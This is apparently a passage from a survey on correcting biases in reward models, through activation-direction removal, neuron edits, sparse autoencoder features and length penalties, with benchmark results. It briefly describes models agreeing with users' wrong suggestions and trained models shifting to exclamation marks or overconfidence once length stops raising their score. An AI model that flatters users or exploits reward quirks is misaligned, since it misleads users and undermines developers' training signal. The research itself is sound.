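Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Just before the model computes a score, its internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, h. They run the model on many contrast pairs and average h separately over the versions with more of an attribute (h⁺) and those with less (h⁻). The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which they scale to length one:

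p = (average h⁺ − average h⁻) / ‖average h⁺ − average h⁻‖

For length, h⁺ comes from verbose correct answers and h⁻ from concise correct answers to the same questions. To correct a new response, they remove the part of its internal state that lies along p:

h_corrected = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, the whole component disappears. If the last step is a weighted sum with weights w, the effect on the score r is easy to work out:

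r_corrected = r − α (p · h)(w · p)

Suppose w · p is −0.4, so the model penalises verbosity, and p · h is 1 for a concise answer and 3 for a verbose one. The correction adds 0.4 to the concise answer's score and 1.2 to the verbose answer's, which removes the verbose answer's 0.8-point penalty relative to the concise one. If w · p were +0.4, it would remove a 0.8-point bonus instead. A tester can apply the correction without knowing the direction of the bias, whereas a length penalty or an edited training pair assumes a direction.

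The results match this prediction. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between the old DeBERTa model's scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 after the correction. The Skywork Llama model had scored verbose correct answers too low, and its correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Both changes are in the right direction, even though the pairs used to derive p came only from school mathematics and RewardBench 2 covers many subjects.

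Removing the direction for hedging also worked in all five models, making them more likely to choose a hedged correct answer over a plain wrong one. The models still preferred the direct version where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and switched to the hedged version only where they had ranked the plain answers wrongly. The correction for answer position clearly reduced the variation in three models.

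General accuracy fell slightly, from an average of 70.1 per cent on RewardBench 2 before any correction to 69.3 per cent with all of them applied together. Fein and colleagues' statistical test rules out only a loss of five points or more. The top five models on that leaderboard span about five points, so the averages are more informative than the test.

### Why flattery resisted the correction

The same method did not fix the models' tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues could not make the models agree less with wrong suggestions without also making them agree less with right ones or causing some other loss.

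The models had answered all the test questions correctly without a suggestion. If the removed direction had carried only the suggestion's influence, they would have returned to those answers in both cases. Instead, they became less likely to choose the right answer when the user suggested it, so the direction probably also carried information that helps the models identify a correct answer.

Fein and colleagues place sensitivity to the style of particular language models in the same group. They argue that style is mixed up with content and may affect scores in several ways that change with the prompt. The case is less direct than for flattery because they found this bias through correlations across existing responses, which do not supply ready-made contrast pairs for building a direction.

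A related experiment shows that how much is removed also matters. Fein and colleagues appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which version each model scored highest. A good model should prefer high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on the others. They used a correlation to measure whether the models did this, then removed the directions associated with the three confidence levels.

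| Reward model | No removal | Half (α = 0.5) | Full (α = 1) | Excess (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the Qwen model but eliminated most of it for the two Llama models. The Llama models' preference for confident statements evidently contained information about which questions they could answer. Developers therefore need to choose α separately for each model, using examples that are not in the final test.

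### Which parts of the model should one edit?

A developer could also find and change the parts of the network that produce a bias, instead of removing a direction at the end. The obvious way to choose these parts is attribution, which calculates each part's share of the score. This is easy in many reward models because the final internal state is a sum of contributions from every layer, so the score is also a sum.

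Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared these shares with the results of activation patching. Patching replaces one part's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one and measures how much the score changes. Across 64 parts in each model, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 for an older Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. The rankings would agree if attribution identified the parts that matter.

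On a helpfulness pair, a component in the Skywork model's last layer made the largest direct contribution to the score, at 5.60 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points. Everything later in the network depends on the first layer, while other parts can often compensate for a change near the end. The experiment used only one response pair for each of three qualities, so the exact correlations mean little, but the gap between direct contributions and patching effects is large enough to show that attribution cannot replace intervention.

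A large patching effect does not show that a location is a good place to edit. The Skywork model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses in its helpfulness pairs differed by only 6.4 points on average, so a change of 30 points suggests that the swap disrupted the whole computation. Fein and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by removing a direction at the end of the model, where only the score calculation remains and the effect is predictable.

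Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, make the effect predictable by design. They build a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that the score is a weighted sum of features, most of which are inactive for any one response:

score = Σ zᵢ × wᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activity of feature i, and wᵢ is its weight. Changing wᵢ cannot affect a response in which feature i is inactive. In a case study, changing the weights of some safety-related features shifted scores as expected on the targeted data, with little change elsewhere. The design guarantees much of that result, but not that GPT-4o, which named the features, described them correctly. Contrast pairs could check this by showing whether a feature for profanity, say, responds when a rewriter adds profanity and changes nothing else.

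In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit individual neurons in the reward model. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, the number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and hold them at their median values whenever the model scores a response. They describe this as asking what the margin between two responses' scores would be if the responses were alike in these respects.

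The method selects neurons by correlation across ordinary responses and uses no contrast pairs. A neuron that responds to thoroughness would also correlate with length, so the edit would silence it. Most of the selected neurons are in early layers, where Nadaf's results suggest a change can affect much of the later computation. However, the edits cover only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in one reward model and less than 0.1 per cent in another.

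### Do the changes reach selected responses and trained models?

A correction that works on contrast pairs may have little effect when developers use the reward model to pick the best of several responses or to train a language model.

The evidence that contrasts help a reward model pick the best response is encouraging. In the Crome experiments, Gemma 2 9B wrote several responses to each of 2,985 prompts, different reward models each picked one, and GPT-4 compared the choices. With four responses per prompt, Crome's choice won 28 per cent of the comparisons and the ordinary model's choice won 14 per cent. With 32 responses, Crome won 45 per cent and the ordinary model 22 per cent. Leaving out ties, Crome won about two-thirds of the time in both cases, so its advantage held but did not grow as the selection became stricter. There were fewer ties with 32 responses, probably because the two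 models picked the same response less often.

Fein and colleagues tested their length correction on 64 responses to each of 512 general prompts. The average size of the correlation between length and score within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In four of the five models, the selected responses also did better on a measure that adjusts for length. They built the direction for these prompts from similar prompts rather than reusing the mathematics one, so a developer may need new contrast pairs for each kind of use. On mathematics questions, the correlation fell from 0.08 to 0.01, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, so length bias was apparently not the main cause of wrong selections.

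Shinoda and colleagues also trained language models. They had a reward model pick the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained the language model on those pairs with DPO, the method He and colleagues used to train their explainer. They compared their neuron edits with two methods that correct only for length. One applies a fixed penalty per character, and the other estimates the effect of length from the scores and subtracts it. The table gives results for the reward model FsfairX. For the last two columns, GPT-4 Turbo compared responses from the trained model, Llama 3 8B, with its own.

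| Correction | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | Longer response preferred in training pairs | Win rate adjusted for length | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 63.2% | 37.8% | 49.7% |
| Penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 44.0% | 46.9% |
| Estimated length effect | 59.6% | 80.1% | 41.7% | 43.1% | 47.1% |
| Neuron edits | 89.0% | 49.0% | 63.4% | 39.5% | 51.2% |

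The neuron edits slightly improved both win rates. But they hardly changed how often FsfairX preferred the longer response, or its preferences for the other four features, so less bias in the training pairs is unlikely to explain the better language model. With a smaller reward model, GRM, the edits did reduce the preference for longer responses, from 54.9 to 51.7 per cent. The language model trained on GRM's choices also had higher win rates, although its responses did not become shorter.

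These experiments use the reward model only to choose training pairs, whereas RLHF trains on its scores directly. Nadaf lists as an open question whether a reward model that no longer rewards verbosity on test pairs would also stop rewarding it during RLHF.

### When the correction goes too far

The two length corrections in the table had a much larger effect than the neuron edits and show overcorrection most clearly. Subtracting the estimated length effect raised FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by 30 points and lowered it on the easy ones by 29. The model had gone from favouring elaborate responses to favouring plain ones. Its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the reversal.

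When Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on choices from GRM with the per-character penalty, its responses averaged 1,194 characters, compared with 1,323 before any of this training. They also averaged 0.66 exclamation marks, up from 0.50 without the penalty. Once length was no longer an easy way to raise the score, exclamation marks may have become more important, much as the length penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment made answers more confident and less accurate.

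A developer can guard against this by deciding in advance how strong the preference should be, and the right strength is often not zero. People usually preferred more structure and less length in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, so a model that gave no weight to either would often rank the responses differently from people. The test pairs should also include cases where the better response has the suspect feature, such as a correct proof that needs to be long. A model that has only learned to penalise length will fail on those, even if it passes every test in which the padded answer is worse.
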